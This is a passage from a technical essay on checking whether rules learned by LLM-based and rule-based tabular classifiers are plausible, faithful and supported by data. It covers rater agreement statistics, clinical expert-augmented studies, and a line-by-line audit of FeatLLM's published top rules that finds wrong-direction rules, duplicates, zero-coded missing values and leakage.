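| Defensible threshold | Depends on age: about 140 at 55, about 123 at 75 |
| Confidence | Medium |
| Class on the card | No disease |
| Verdict | Rater A accepts; rater B accepts the direction but questions the threshold |
| Added last | Coverage, importance, number of runs, share with disease among held-out labelled rows |

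The threshold entry uses a common target in exercise testing, 85% of the difference between 220 and the patient's age. By this target, 140 suits a 55-year-old but is demanding for a 75-year-old, so the rule partly measures age. A rater who had only accepted or rejected the rule would probably not have recorded this.

The direction should always be relative to all rows, meaning whether people who satisfy the condition are more or less likely to have the disease than people in general. As the blood pressure example showed, a rule that corrects for another column can fail this test and still improve the predictions, so it needs a note on the sheet rather than a simple rejection.

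The time of recording matters because a column filled in after the outcome may reveal it, a problem known as leakage. The reason should also account for what people do about the condition. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known model of death from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This matched the records, because hospitals treated those patients faster and more aggressively, but a doctor who expected asthma to raise the risk would have been right about the disease. Using the model to decide who could go home would have been dangerous.

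### False cards and agreement between raters

To check whether raters can tell good rules from bad ones, the organiser can mix in unmarked control rules. Some give the wrong class, such as "disease" for "maximum heart rate above 140". Others have a moved threshold, such as "above 100", which nearly everyone who completes an exercise test would satisfy. If raters accept 90% of the genuine rules but also 70% of those with the wrong class, the 90% is weak evidence that the genuine rules make sense.

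If the language model got a rule's direction wrong, the swapped version, meant as a false control, is the correct one. So when a rater rejects the model's rule and accepts the swapped version, the rule's direction is worth checking against the data.

Two raters are the minimum, since one person's verdicts cannot show how much depends on that person. Suppose two raters judge 40 rules:

| | B accepts | B rejects |
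|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 26 | 6 |
| A rejects | 4 | 4 |

They agree on 30 of the 40, or 75%. But both accept most rules, so they would often agree even if they answered at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater accepts a rule. Rater A accepts 80% of the rules and rater B accepts 75%. By chance, both would accept 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the rules and both would reject 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%, so p_e is 0.65. Kappa is then 0.10 / 0.35, or 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

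With only 40 rules, this figure has a standard error of about 0.20, so anything from −0.1 to 0.7 is compatible with the data. Kappa also depends on how often raters accept. If the same two people had both accepted 15 rules, both rejected 15, and disagreed on the same ten, their raw agreement would still be 75% but kappa would be 0.50. Adding enough controls to give raters something to reject makes kappa more informative. A report should include the full table, because two very different tables can produce the same kappa.

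### Clinicians against 24,508 patients

The fullest test of this kind of inspection predates rules written by language models. Gennatas and colleagues, including a co-developer of RuleFit, used that method to predict in-hospital death from 17 variables in the records of 24,508 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. RuleFit kept 126 rules.

Fifteen clinicians then judged all 126 rules. For each rule, they saw the typical value and range of each variable among the patients who satisfied it, next to the same figures for all patients. They rated how being in that group of patients changed the risk of death, on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". They did not see how many patients in the group had died. On average they took 41 minutes, or about 20 seconds per rule.

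The team ranked the rules twice, by the clinicians' average rating and by the actual death rate, and subtracted the first rank from the second. A gap of −49 means that a group of patients ranked 49 positions higher in risk by the clinicians' ratings than by its death rate. Overall, the two rankings agreed reasonably well. When the team divided the rules into five sets by the clinicians' ratings, the death rate rose from each set to the next.

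They then examined the twelve rules with the most extreme gaps, six in each direction. One covered patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a person is. Clinicians considered these patients gravely ill, but fewer died than expected. This happened because staff cannot assess responsiveness in a patient with a breathing tube, and the database gave such patients the lowest possible score. Among patients with a score below 8, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of those with one. Researchers had used the database in thousands of papers and had largely ignored this problem.

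Two other rules concerned the oxygen ratio, which is high when the lungs work well. Clinicians rated a high ratio as low risk, but the death rate among patients with one was higher than they expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled in the average, 332.6. The rules' thresholds, about 337 and 342, were just above that average, so the rules excluded every patient with a filled-in value. Most of those patients had no breathing tube, while 60% of the patients with a real measurement had one. Among patients with a ratio above 337, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one. The model had learned to use the ratio as a stand-in for the tube, which the table did not record.

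In five of the six rules where clinicians most overestimated the risk, the median oxygen ratio shown to them was exactly 332.6. Groups that differ in age and heart rate are unlikely to share a median to one decimal place by chance. The "coding to check" line on the record sheet is meant for clues like this.

The oxygen ratio also shows that a model and clinicians can agree that a variable is important but use it differently. It was the most important variable for predicting both death and the clinicians' ratings, but the clinicians were responding to how well the lungs worked, while the model was mostly detecting whether the patient had a breathing tube.

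However, Gennatas and colleagues attribute six of the twelve largest gaps to mistakes by the clinicians, who overestimated the risk for people over 80 in otherwise fairly good condition and underestimated the risk from high levels of urea or bilirubin, two substances that build up in the blood when the kidneys or liver fail. The remaining three rules combined low coma scores with low heart rates, so the coding fault probably affected those as well. In this study, then, about half of the largest gaps came from expert error and the rest probably came from faults in the data.

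### What the objections did for accuracy

Gennatas and colleagues also retrained the model after dropping the rules with the largest gaps. Accuracy fell on test patients from the same database, as expected, because RuleFit had selected those rules for how well they worked on that data, including its faults. A later version of the hospital's records recoded some variables and added patients from 2008 to 2012. Dropping the same rules improved accuracy on both the recoded data and the new patients.

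Accuracy dropped again when the team kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, because the model had become too simple. With a moderate cut-off, the model needed about 400 training patients to reach its best accuracy, while the full set of rules needed about 800. The advantage disappeared when training and test patients both came from the new version. A domain check therefore helped when the data changed after training, but it would have looked harmful in a test on data similar to the training data.

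A later study, *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect of the same kind. Its model predicted when children in intensive care could have a breathing tube removed. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists judged 46 rules. Dropping the three most disputed rules raised AUC at a second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799 and lowered it at the first from 0.817 to 0.814, a difference that could be chance. The team considers the gain too small to matter clinically. The two hospitals belonged to the same medical system and their patients were fairly similar, which left little room for improvement.

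The same comparison is harder for a few-shot classifier, because four labelled rows are too few to estimate how common the disease is among people who satisfy a rule. Even 100 labelled rows give only a rough estimate: if 30 of them satisfy the rule and half of those have the disease, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Developers can often obtain a few hundred extra labels for checking, but if they cannot, the domain check depends entirely on the raters' opinions.

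Time also limits how many rules people can judge. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* describes an intensive care warning system that began with 3,198 rules and had 389 left after automatic selection. At the speeds in the two studies above, each clinician would need two to three hours to judge 389 rules.

### How raters go wrong

Raters who agree can still share a mistake. In the study by Digitale and colleagues, the most disputed rule described children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. The clinicians rated their chances of successful tube removal within the next 12 hours as high, but none of these children had succeeded in the training data. The team suspects the clinicians misread the card and imagined children whom a doctor had already judged ready at 12 hours. The rule covered children who were simply still on the ventilator at that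 point, most of whom were not ready.

The team divided each rule's gap by the spread of the clinicians' answers, so objections counted for more when the clinicians agreed. This is sensible if their errors are independent, but it gives the most weight to a misreading they all share. In this case, the clinicians may have been right to object to the rule, though for a poor reason. The group's success rate was zero in the training data but 20% among test patients at the first hospital and 40% at the second, so the training figure was also misleading. Dropping this rule alone produced most of the gain at the second hospital.

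The choice of raters also affects which rules rank as most disputed. When Digitale and colleagues used only the senior doctors' answers, eight of the eleven most disputed rules stayed on the list and three were replaced.

The length of a rule can also affect how plausible people find it. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*, crowdsourced about 3,000 judgements of rules. The participants showed no strong preference for short rules, although designers of rule-based systems usually assume that people prefer them. In some domains, the participants slightly preferred longer rules.

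The conjunction fallacy may explain the preference for longer rules. Tversky and Kahneman made it famous with a description of a politically engaged woman named Linda. Many people judged it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Similarly, an extra condition can make a rule sound more specific and better informed. Adding "and age at least 40" to "body mass index at least 30" can never increase the number of people covered, but it may raise or lower the share of them who have diabetes. Preferring the longer rule is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but the preference should depend on what the extra condition adds rather than on length alone.

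The organiser can easily test whether a rule's length influences the raters by adding an irrelevant condition to a genuine rule as a control. If acceptance goes up, length is influencing them. It also helps to have raters judge each condition separately before they judge the combination, especially for systems such as CLIPPER that join several tests with "and".

Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2021) review twenty cognitive biases in *A Review of Possible Effects of Cognitive Biases on Interpretation of Rule-Based Machine Learning Models*. Most of their evidence comes from general psychology, and they call for experiments on machine-learned rules. Their list is therefore more useful for choosing controls to try than for estimating how wrong raters usually are.

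### Language models as raters

A language model can judge hundreds of rules cheaply. AgentScore's full procedure makes up to about 220 model calls and costs around $1.12, or half a cent per call. Gennatas and colleagues paid 15 clinicians $100 each to judge 126 rules.

AgentScore applies a statistical screen before any judgement of meaning. A proposed rule must reach an AUC of at least 0.60 by itself on validation patients, and it must not cover nearly the same positive patients as a rule already kept. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC has a simple form:

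AUC = ½ + ½(a − b)

where a is the share of positive patients who satisfy the rule and b is the share of negative patients who do. An AUC of 0.60 therefore requires a difference of at least 20 percentage points. A rule written in the wrong direction has an AUC below 0.5 and fails. So does a rare rule, however accurate: one that covers 10% of positive patients and no negative ones has an AUC of only 0.55.

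Rules that pass go to a separate language model call, called the clinical plausibility agent. The model is prompted to act as a clinical expert and consider whether the direction of risk makes sense, the thresholds are physiologically reasonable, and a doctor could use the rule at the bedside. It returns "plausible" or "not plausible" with a brief reason, and cannot change or rank the rules.

The printed prompt has a placeholder for the rule but none for the outcome. Unless the program adds the outcome elsewhere, the model has to judge the direction of risk without knowing whether the task is to predict death or a long hospital stay. The same rule can indicate a higher risk of death and a lower risk of a long stay, since a patient who dies on the first day has a short stay.

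Some rules that passed the review would raise questions on a record sheet. AgentScore's checklist for predicting death in heart failure patients gives a point for creatinine between 1.5 and 5.0. Higher creatinine normally means worse kidney function, yet a patient at 6.0 gets no point. The upper limit may be justified, since very high values can indicate that a patient is on long-term dialysis. But a rater who had to write down a defensible threshold first would at least have asked why the limit is there.

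Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested simplified versions of AgentScore, but none removed only the plausibility review, so its own contribution is unknown. The full system averaged an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.69 without the overlap check and 0.59 for a single language model without the screening loop.

In a survey, 18 clinicians also compared four AgentScore checklists with scores from FasterRisk, an earlier method. In 85% of comparisons, they thought the AgentScore checklist better matched the reasoning in clinical guidelines. However, the checklists' simpler one-point format may have influenced them. They also judged finished checklists rather than the individual rules the review had accepted or rejected, so the survey cannot show how often a doctor would have agreed with the review's decisions.

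In the main experiments, GPT-5 both wrote the rules and reviewed them. A model that has learned something false about a disease may write a rule based on that error and then approve the rule for the same reason. Using models from different developers only partly solves this, because they learn from much of the same text. Agreement between two model calls is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two doctors, and kappa between the calls can be high because they share the same errors.

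A second model call can still catch slips. A reviewer that sees only the condition and has to state a direction could expose a contradiction like GPT-3.5's two statements about non-anginal pain in the Heart example. The same controls work for models as for people. If a model accepts most rules with the wrong class, its approval of the genuine rules is weak evidence that they are correct.

AgentScore's screen reduces the circularity because it depends on patient outcomes, which the language model did not write. A rule based on a false belief shared by writer and reviewer will usually fail the screen if the validation patients' outcomes don't support it. The eight main tasks have more than a thousand validation patients, so a useless rule has almost no chance of reaching 0.60 by luck. With FeatLLM's four labelled rows, the screen would be nearly worthless, because a rule that each row had a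 50% chance of satisfying, regardless of its class, would pass 31% of the time.

Even a large sample does not protect against faults in the data. The rule "creatinine in the top quarter", from AgentScore's checklist for predicting acute kidney injury, is plausible and passed the screen. But doctors diagnose acute kidney injury partly from a rise in creatinine, and in the paper the inputs for this task can include measurements taken up to 245 hours after admission. If some came after the injury began, the rule partly restates the diagnosis. The plausibility prompt does not cover when staff took the measurement.

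## A published table of top rules, checked line by line

FeatLLM's published rules are a good test of this procedure, because most of the tables behind them are public. In an appendix, Han and colleagues list the rules with the largest weights, three for each of the 31 classes in their 13 datasets, except arithmetic sequences, which has four, for a total of 94. They write that each rule "intuitively aligns well with the task description". Public data or simple algebra is enough to check the direction of 69 of the rules. Of those, 57 point the right way, eight point the wrong way, and four have no clear relation to the answer.

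Han and colleagues do not say who judged the rules, what counted as aligning well, how many labelled rows the classifiers had, or how they combined the weights from twenty runs into one ranking. They print no weights or coverage, so a reader cannot tell by how much the third rule for a class ranked above the fourth.

The rules contain one clue about the sample size. Cultivars is a table of soybean varieties, and six varieties appear in its three rules for low yield. GPT-3.5 is very unlikely to have learned how these varieties yield, because the table became public after its training. If the names came from labelled examples of low yield, the balanced sample had at least 12 rows, which means 16 shots or more. This is only a guess, because the names could also have come from the prompt's list of categories.

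As on the record sheet, a rule points the right way if its class is more common among the rows that satisfy it than in the whole table. This is equivalent to the rule, used alone, having an AUC above 0.5, so the results can be compared with Han and colleagues' measurement of rule quality.

### Rules that point the wrong way

One of the top rules for predicting that a person in the Adult census dataset earns more than $50,000 is that they work as a machine operator or inspector, in protective services, in clerical work or in the armed forces. In the full dataset, 23.93% of people earn that much, according to BigML, a machine-learning company. The table below uses the public training file, which has about two thirds of the rows.

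| Occupation | People | Above $50,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 3,770 | 507 | 13% |
| Machine operator or inspector | 2,002 | 250 | 12% |
| Protective services | 649 | 211 | 33% |
| Armed forces | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| All four | 6,430 | 969 | 15% |
| Everyone else | 26,131 | 6,872 | 26% |

The rule is wrong as evidence of a high income. Only protective services belongs on the rule's list of occupations, and it accounts for a tenth of the people who satisfy the rule. Including the armed forces makes little difference, because a count by occupation from Simon's Rock, a college, has only nine people in that group.

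A rater thinking of current wages might accept the rule. The records come from the 1994 census database, as YData's *Dataset statistics* notes, and $50,000 was a much higher income then. Checking only whether the classifier uses sensible columns would not catch the mistake, because the rule uses a relevant column, occupation, in the wrong direction. In BigML's decision tree, occupation is the third most important of 13 columns, just behind capital gains and education.

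A small sample can give such a rule a large weight. The rule holds for 12% of high earners and 22% of everyone else. In a four-shot sample with two people from each group, there is still a 14% chance that at least one high earner satisfies the rule and neither of the others does. Training would then raise the rule's weight, and averaging the twenty runs would not remove the error, because all the runs use the same labelled rows.

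The other five rules for Adult pass. Of people whose education stopped at high school or earlier, 13% earn more than $50,000, compared with 43% of those with an associate degree or higher. Only 6.5% of people in the marital-status rule's categories, such as unmarried and separated, earn that much. About six in ten people with a capital gain do. The opposite rule, "capital gain is zero or less", is associated with the correct income class but carries little information, because 92% of people satisfy it.

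Bank has two wrong rules, and both look more sensible than Adult's. The task is to predict which clients of a Portuguese bank subscribe to a term deposit after a marketing call. An age of 18 to 30 is a top rule for "no", and an age of 40 to 60 is a top rule for "yes". It is easy to find a reason for this, since middle-aged people tend to have more savings. The clients did the opposite:

| Age | Clients | Subscribed | Share |
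|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 30 | 7,030 | 1,145 | 16.3% |
| 31 to 40 | 17,687 | 1,812 | 10.2% |
| 41 to 50 | 11,239 | 1,019 | 9.1% |
| 51 to 60 | 8,067 | 811 | 10.1% |
| Over 60 | 1,188 | 502 | 42.3% |
| All | 45,211 | 5,289 | 11.7% |

Young clients subscribed more often than average, and clients between 41 and 60 less often. Neither rule covers people over 60, the group most likely to subscribe. The remaining four Bank rules predict in the right direction. The best is "type of contact unknown" for "no", since only 4.1% of those clients subscribed. The weakest is "secondary or unknown education" for "no", since 10.8% of those clients subscribed. That rule leaves out clients with primary education, who subscribed least of any education group (8.6%).

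The Car task is to rate each car as unacceptable, acceptable, good or very good. Its rules are unusually easy to check because the dataset contains every possible combination of six attributes, 1,728 cars in all, so the shares have no sampling error. In ten of the twelve rules, the condition makes the stated class more likely. The strongest rule is "safety is low" for "unacceptable", since all 576 cars with low safety are rated unacceptable.

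The two failures are the rules "two doors" and "very high price" for "acceptable". Overall, 22.2% of cars are acceptable, but only 18.8% of two-door cars and 16.7% of very expensive ones are. The same two conditions are also top rules for "unacceptable", where they are correct. The price rule does separate "acceptable" from the two better ratings, because no very expensive car is good or very good. But a very high price is stronger evidence for "unacceptable", and a reader who saw only the list for "acceptable" would wrongly conclude that it makes a car more likely to be acceptable.

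For two other suspect rules, the evidence is about the whole column rather than the exact threshold. In Blood, a table of 748 blood donors in Taiwan, the rule "recency above 16" predicts "yes, the person donated". UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Blood Transfusion Service Center* defines recency as months since the last donation, so a high value means a long absence. Donors who came back had last given blood an average of 5.5 months earlier, compared with 10.8 months for those who did not. The rule could be right only if the trend reversed among people who had been away longest, which seems unlikely. The column's name may have caused the mistake, since "high recency" sounds like a recent donation.

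The wording of the task may not have helped. The question in the Blood prompt is "Did the person donate blood?", but everyone in the table had donated at least once. According to a copy of the original documentation at MIT OpenCourseWare, the real question is whether the person donated in March 2007, and raters should get that version.

The other suspect rule is in the Communities table, which describes 1,994 American communities. The task is to predict whether violent crime is low, medium or high. One rule for "high" is that RentLowQ, the rent that a quarter of rented homes fall below, is at least 0.6. But this column's correlation with violent crime is about −0.25, so areas with higher rents tend to have less crime, not more. The other two rules for "high" are low home ownership and a large number of children born to unmarried parents, and both agree with the correlations.

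### Rules that repeat each other

Two of the three top rules for each class in Blood are the same rule in different units. One uses frequency, the number of donations, and the other uses "monetary", a marketing term that here means the total volume of blood donated in cubic centimetres. The rules for "no" are "frequency at most 2" and "monetary at most 500", and the rules for "yes" are "frequency above 2" and "monetary above 500".

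Inria's *The blood transfusion dataset*, a page from a machine-learning course, reports that the number of donations and the total volume donated are perfectly correlated. Every donor therefore lies on one straight line, which any two donors with different totals are enough to find. One donor gave blood 50 times for a total of 12,500 cubic centimetres, and another gave 13 times for 3,250. Both come to 250 per donation, so two donations always total 500 cubic centimetres.

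The four rules therefore all make the same split, between donors with up to two donations and those with more. The split is in the right direction, since donors who came back had given 7.8 times on average and the others 4.8 times. But counting these as four good rules out of six counts the same fact four times. The other two rules are the recency rule and "time at most 16" for "no", where time is the number of months since a person's first donation. Average time is nearly the same in both groups, so it doesn't show whether the time rule is right.

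The extra rule for arithmetic sequences also repeats another rule. These sequences come from Sequence-type, an artificial table in which each row has five numbers and the task is to name the pattern. The first rule is num2 + (num2 − num1) = num3, and the fourth is num3 − (num2 − num1) = num2. Moving (num2 − num1) across the equals sign turns either rule into the other.

In Cultivars, the rules only partly copy each other. Two varieties, GNS7700 IPRO and MONSOY M8606I2X, appear in all three rules for low yield. The table has 40 varieties with eight rows each. The three rules cover 24, 32 and 32 rows, but only 48 different rows in total, or 15% of the table. One rule for high yield lists MANU IPRO twice.

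### Missing values recorded as zero

"Cholesterol below 200" is a top rule for "no disease" in the Heart table, and doctors would probably accept it as evidence against heart disease. But one patient in the published prompt satisfies it with an impossible cholesterol of 0. Of the 918 patients in the table, 172 have a cholesterol of 0, and 152 of those (88%) have heart disease. Most of the zeros belong to 123 Swiss patients whose cholesterol nobody recorded, nearly all of whom had the disease.

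The zeros are enough to reverse the relation between cholesterol and disease:

| Patients | Average with disease | Average without disease |
|---|---|---|
| All 918 | 176 | 227 |
| The 746 with a real measurement | 251 | 239 |

About half of the patients who satisfy the rule do so only because their value is recorded as zero. For the rule to be evidence for the right class, fewer than about a quarter of those who satisfy it with a real measurement could have heart disease. Among all patients with a real measurement, 48% do. The rule is therefore almost certainly evidence for the wrong class in this table, even though it is medically reasonable. Treating the zeros as missing would probably fix it.

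The patient in the prompt, labelled "no", is one of only 20 patients with a zero and no disease. A developer who looked only at the four labelled rows would have seen a zero that seemed to support the rule.

The other five Heart rules pass. For example, 85% of patients with angina during exercise have heart disease, compared with 35% of patients without angina. The disease is also more common in patients with high fasting blood sugar, at 79% compared with 48% of other patients.

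Diabetes, a table of 768 women, has the same coding problem, but it does less harm. Insulin is 0 for 374 of them and skin thickness is 0 for 227, and these zeros stand for missing measurements. Two rules use these columns, "insulin at least 150" and "skin thickness at least 20 and age at least 45", and both predict "diabetes". A woman whose measurement is missing cannot satisfy the rule that uses it, so the rules do not apply to many patients, but they do not count those patients toward the wrong class. All six Diabetes rules agree with the class averages. Women with diabetes had higher average glucose (141 against 110) and body mass index (35 against 30), and were older.

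### Columns that contain the answer

The clearest leakage is in NHANES, a health survey where the task is to predict whether a person is a senior. The top rules include "RIDAGEYR at least 60" for "senior" and "RIDAGEYR below 60" for "non-senior", where RIDAGEYR is the person's age in years. The label was derived from that column, so a classifier can get the label directly from it.

A plausibility check would not reject these rules, because age is sensible evidence of being a senior. Someone who looks up the column's code to answer the record sheet's question about what it measures will find that it records age, which defines the label. They will also find that the threshold is wrong. The dataset defines seniors as people aged 65 or older, so everyone from 60 to 64 satisfies the rule for the wrong class.

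The leak in NHANES helped a competing method more than it helped FeatLLM. TabLLM, an earlier method that fine-tunes a language model on the labelled rows, reached an AUC of 1.00 on NHANES with eight labelled rows, while FeatLLM reached 0.93. Across the 11 tables on which both methods ran, FeatLLM's average AUC at four shots was 0.779, compared with 0.703 for TabLLM. Without NHANES, FeatLLM's lead grows, with averages of 0.764 and 0.673. The leak therefore inflates both averages but doesn't explain FeatLLM's lead.

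Two of the top rules for Myocardial legitimately use a column that raises a similar suspicion. The task is to predict chronic heart failure after a heart attack, and the column, ZSN_A, also records chronic heart failure. According to the documentation, ZSN_A covers the patient's earlier medical history, while the label describes a complication of the current heart attack. Doctors know the history when the patient arrives, so a rule can use it to predict the complication.

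The patient counts and FeatLLM's scores are also evidence against leakage. Only 178 of the 1,700 patients had a recorded history of heart failure, but 394 had the complication, so at least 216 of them had no such history on record. Even if all 178 had developed the complication, the history alone would give an AUC of 0.73. FeatLLM scored only 0.53 at four shots and 0.61 at 64. The suspicion arises partly because the prompt asks whether the patient's data "show chronic heart failure", which could refer to either the history column or the complication column.

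Solution-mix has rules that give the answer exactly without any leakage. Each row has the volumes and concentrations of four solutions, and the task is to say whether the mixture has a concentration above 0.5. The top rule for "yes" is

(C₁V₁ + C₂V₂ + C₃V₃ + C₄V₄) / (V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + V₄) > 0.5

where C is a concentration and V a volume. This is the correct formula for the concentration of a mixture, and the top rule for "no" is its exact opposite. The columns are the ingredients of a calculation that the task asks for, and none of them holds the result. FeatLLM reached an AUC of 1.00 with four labelled rows, which no amount of curve fitting on four rows would be likely to achieve. GPT-3.5 evidently knew the formula.

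Three of the other rules for this table are rough but correct, such as "C₁ at most 0.1" for "no". The last rule is "V₁ at most 0.5" for "yes", but V₁ alone doesn't favor either answer, because adding more of the first solution strengthens the mixture if that solution is stronger than the rest and weakens it otherwise.

### Plausible rules with nothing behind them

Credit-g describes 1,000 loan applicants in Germany, of whom 70% are good risks. One top rule for "yes" is having at most one dependent. This rule barely separates good risks from bad, although it sounds reasonable because fewer dependents leave more money for repayments. It covers 85% of applicants, and 69.9% of them are good risks, compared with 70.3% of the remaining applicants.

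The two rules about existing loans are hardly better. "More than two existing credits" is a rule for "no", but only 34 applicants satisfy it. Of these, 8 (24%) are bad risks, a little below the 30% in the whole table, and with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The opposite rule, "at most two", covers the other 966 applicants, so it does little to separate good risks from bad. The three rules on housing and property do work. For instance, 40% of applicants who rent or live rent-free are bad risks, against 26% of homeowners.

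Here too, the question in the prompt, "Does this person receive a credit?", does not match the label, which records whether the person is a good or bad credit risk. A bank may refuse someone with several loans even if such people usually repay, so a rater could accept the rule on existing credits for the prompt's question but reject it for predicting credit risk.

### Rules a reader cannot judge

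Few people outside Brazilian farming could say whether the soybean variety NEO 760 CE yields well. A rater who accepts a rule based on such a name without knowing the variety is judging only whether the sentence looks like a rule. An agronomist could check the names against field trials, but anyone else would honestly have to record "cannot judge". The other two rules for high yield use pods per plant and grains per pod, which clearly relate to yield. One of them has a threshold of 2.56, which looks like it came from a labelled row rather than from general knowledge.

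The Communities dataset's author rescaled every column to run from 0 to 1. The 0.4 in "PctHousOwnOcc at most 0.4" is therefore a position on that scale, though a reader would probably take the rule to mean that at most 40% of homes have an owner living in them. A reader can still judge the rule's direction, but not its threshold. The three rules for "medium" crime are all ranges on this scale, such as 0.3 to 0.6, and knowing that a column rises or falls with crime is not enough to tell whether its middle range belongs to the "medium" class.

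Checking the Myocardial rules requires a specialist. One rule for heart failure is "n_r_ecg_p_04 = no", meaning that the electrocardiogram on arrival did not show frequent extra heartbeats. The absence of an abnormality is strange evidence of disease, and most patients satisfy the rule anyway. A rule for the "no" class is that the patient received the blood thinner heparin, which depends on doctors' decisions as well as the patient's condition.

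One rule for geometric sequences may contain a misprint. It appears as num1 × (num2 / num2) = num2, which is true only if the first two numbers are equal. The next rule is num2 × (num4 / num3) = num3, which is correct for any geometric sequence. Shifting that rule back by one place gives num1 × (num3 / num2) = num2, which is probably the intended version. If the classifier had used the printed version, almost no training row would have satisfied it, so it would have been unlikely to reach the top three. Only the original code could show which version was used.

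The rules for Collatz sequences are harder to score. In such a sequence, an even number is followed by its half, and an odd number by three times itself plus one. Two of the rules are "num2 is even" and "num1 is greater than num2". Every Collatz sequence satisfies at least one of them, because the second number is even if the first is odd, and smaller than the first if the first is even. Other sequences can satisfy them too, so how useful these rules are depends on how Han and colleagues generated the other sequences.

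### The tally and the published measurement

The table below counts the verdicts. The verdicts for Blood, Communities and Diabetes, for Bank's rule on account balance, and for Heart's rules on age and cholesterol are based on class averages or correlations, because the share of each class among the rows that satisfy the rule was not available. The verdicts for the two artificial tables are based on algebra. Despite the leakage, the two NHANES age rules count as right because they point in the right direction.

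The last column breaks down by dataset Han and colleagues' share of rules with an AUC above 0.5 after their weight cut-off.

| Dataset | Right way | Wrong way | No clear relation | Not settled | Han and colleagues: AUC above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Bank | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 95.8% |
| Blood | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 97.5% |
| Car | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 84.9% |
| Communities | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 88.9% |
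| Credit-g | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 80.2% |
| Diabetes | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.2% |
| Heart | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 92.4% |
| Myocardial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 74.4% |
| Cultivars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 92.7% |
| NHANES | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 83.2% |
| Sequence-type | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 98.5% |
| Solution-mix | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100.0% |
| All | 57 | 8 | 4 | 25 | 91.1% |

Of the 69 settled rules, 83% point the right way. This is below the 91.1% average for all rules that passed the cut-off, even though the rules in the table have the largest weights. If all 25 unsettled rules turned out to be right, the figure would still be only 87%. The gap is small enough to be chance, and the two measurements may come from classifiers with different numbers of labelled rows. Still, the table gives no sign that a larger weight makes a rule more likely to be true.

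The 91.1% pass rate also overstates the share of informative rules, because a rule unrelated to the answer will pass with an AUC slightly above 0.5 about half the time. Suppose a share u of the rules is informative and points the right way, and the rest are unrelated to the answer. The share that passes is then u + (1 − u)/2, so u is twice the pass rate minus one. By this estimate, 91.1% corresponds to 82% informative rules, and the 78.9% from before training corresponds to 58%. For Myocardial, a pass rate of 74.4% corresponds to 49%, which is consistent with a classifier that did little better than guessing.

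Someone who only read the rules would probably catch some of the eight wrong ones, such as those that treat clerical work as a sign of high income or a long absence as a sign of a returning donor. They would probably miss Bank's two age rules and Heart's cholesterol rule, and they would accept Credit-g's rule about the number of dependents. In each of those cases, a count over a few hundred labelled rows would have been more useful than a second opinion.

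## What agreement with domain meaning shows about faithfulness

If everyone who reads a classifier's top rules finds them sensible, that answers one of the four questions, whether the rules are plausible, because plausible rules are those that readers find convincing. It is weaker evidence on whether the rules are faithful to the classifier, whether they are faithful to the language model, and whether the data support them.

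### A short list and the whole classifier

A rule whose code passes its tests is part of the classifier, so it is faithful to the classifier whether or not anyone finds it sensible. A list of the top three rules can still mislead, because FeatLLM adds up the weights of all the rules a row satisfies for each class. Suppose the top rules for "disease" in one run are "age at least 50", "angina during exercise" and "high fasting blood sugar", with weights of 0.15, 0.14 and 0.13, and every other rule has a weight of 0.10. A patient who satisfies those three, no other "disease" rule and seven "no disease" rules scores 0.42 for "disease" and 0.70 for "no disease". The run gives this patient a 43% probability of disease and predicts "no disease", although all three listed rules favor "disease".

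Decision trees such as LLMT's have a similar problem. A rule low in the tree applies only to the rows that the rules above it send there, so it can mean something different when read alone.

A reader can measure how much a list leaves out by scoring a few hundred unlabelled rows using only the listed rules and counting how often the predictions match the full classifier's. The count needs a baseline because, if the full classifier puts 80% of rows in one class, always predicting that class already gives 80% agreement.

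### The language model's own decisions

The rules a language model writes are weak evidence of how it would decide the same cases itself. As a baseline for FeatLLM, Han and colleagues put the labelled rows in a prompt and had GPT-3.5 classify new rows directly. On Solution-mix, with four labelled rows, GPT-3.5 reached an AUC of 0.74. The rules it wrote for the same task reached 1.00 because they included the exact formula for the concentration of a mixture. The direct scores were coarse, since each came from only three sampled answers, but GPT-3.5 would still have reached 1.00 if it had applied the formula every time. It could evidently write the formula but did not use it reliably when classifying rows.

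Across the 11 tables where both methods ran, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.68 when classifying directly and 0.78 through FeatLLM. However, *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) found that on 32 real tables, prompting a language model directly did at least as well as FeatLLM at every number of shots.

Even if the rules and the language model are equally accurate, they may classify many rows differently. Two classifiers with 80% accuracy can disagree on up to 40% of rows. The direct test is to have the language model classify a few hundred rows without seeing the rules, then calculate its agreement with the rule-based classifier using Cohen's kappa.

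### Why a sensible list changes the odds so little

Most readers inspect a classifier's rules to find out whether it is sound, meaning that the rules hold for the cases it will score. But FeatLLM prompts the language model for conditions that "make sense", so the rules tend to be plausible whether or not the classifier is sound. Checking that they are plausible therefore cannot separate sound classifiers from unsound ones, because nearly all of them pass.

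Bayes' rule gives the value of a pass:

P(sound | pass) = a·s / (a·s + b·(1 − s))

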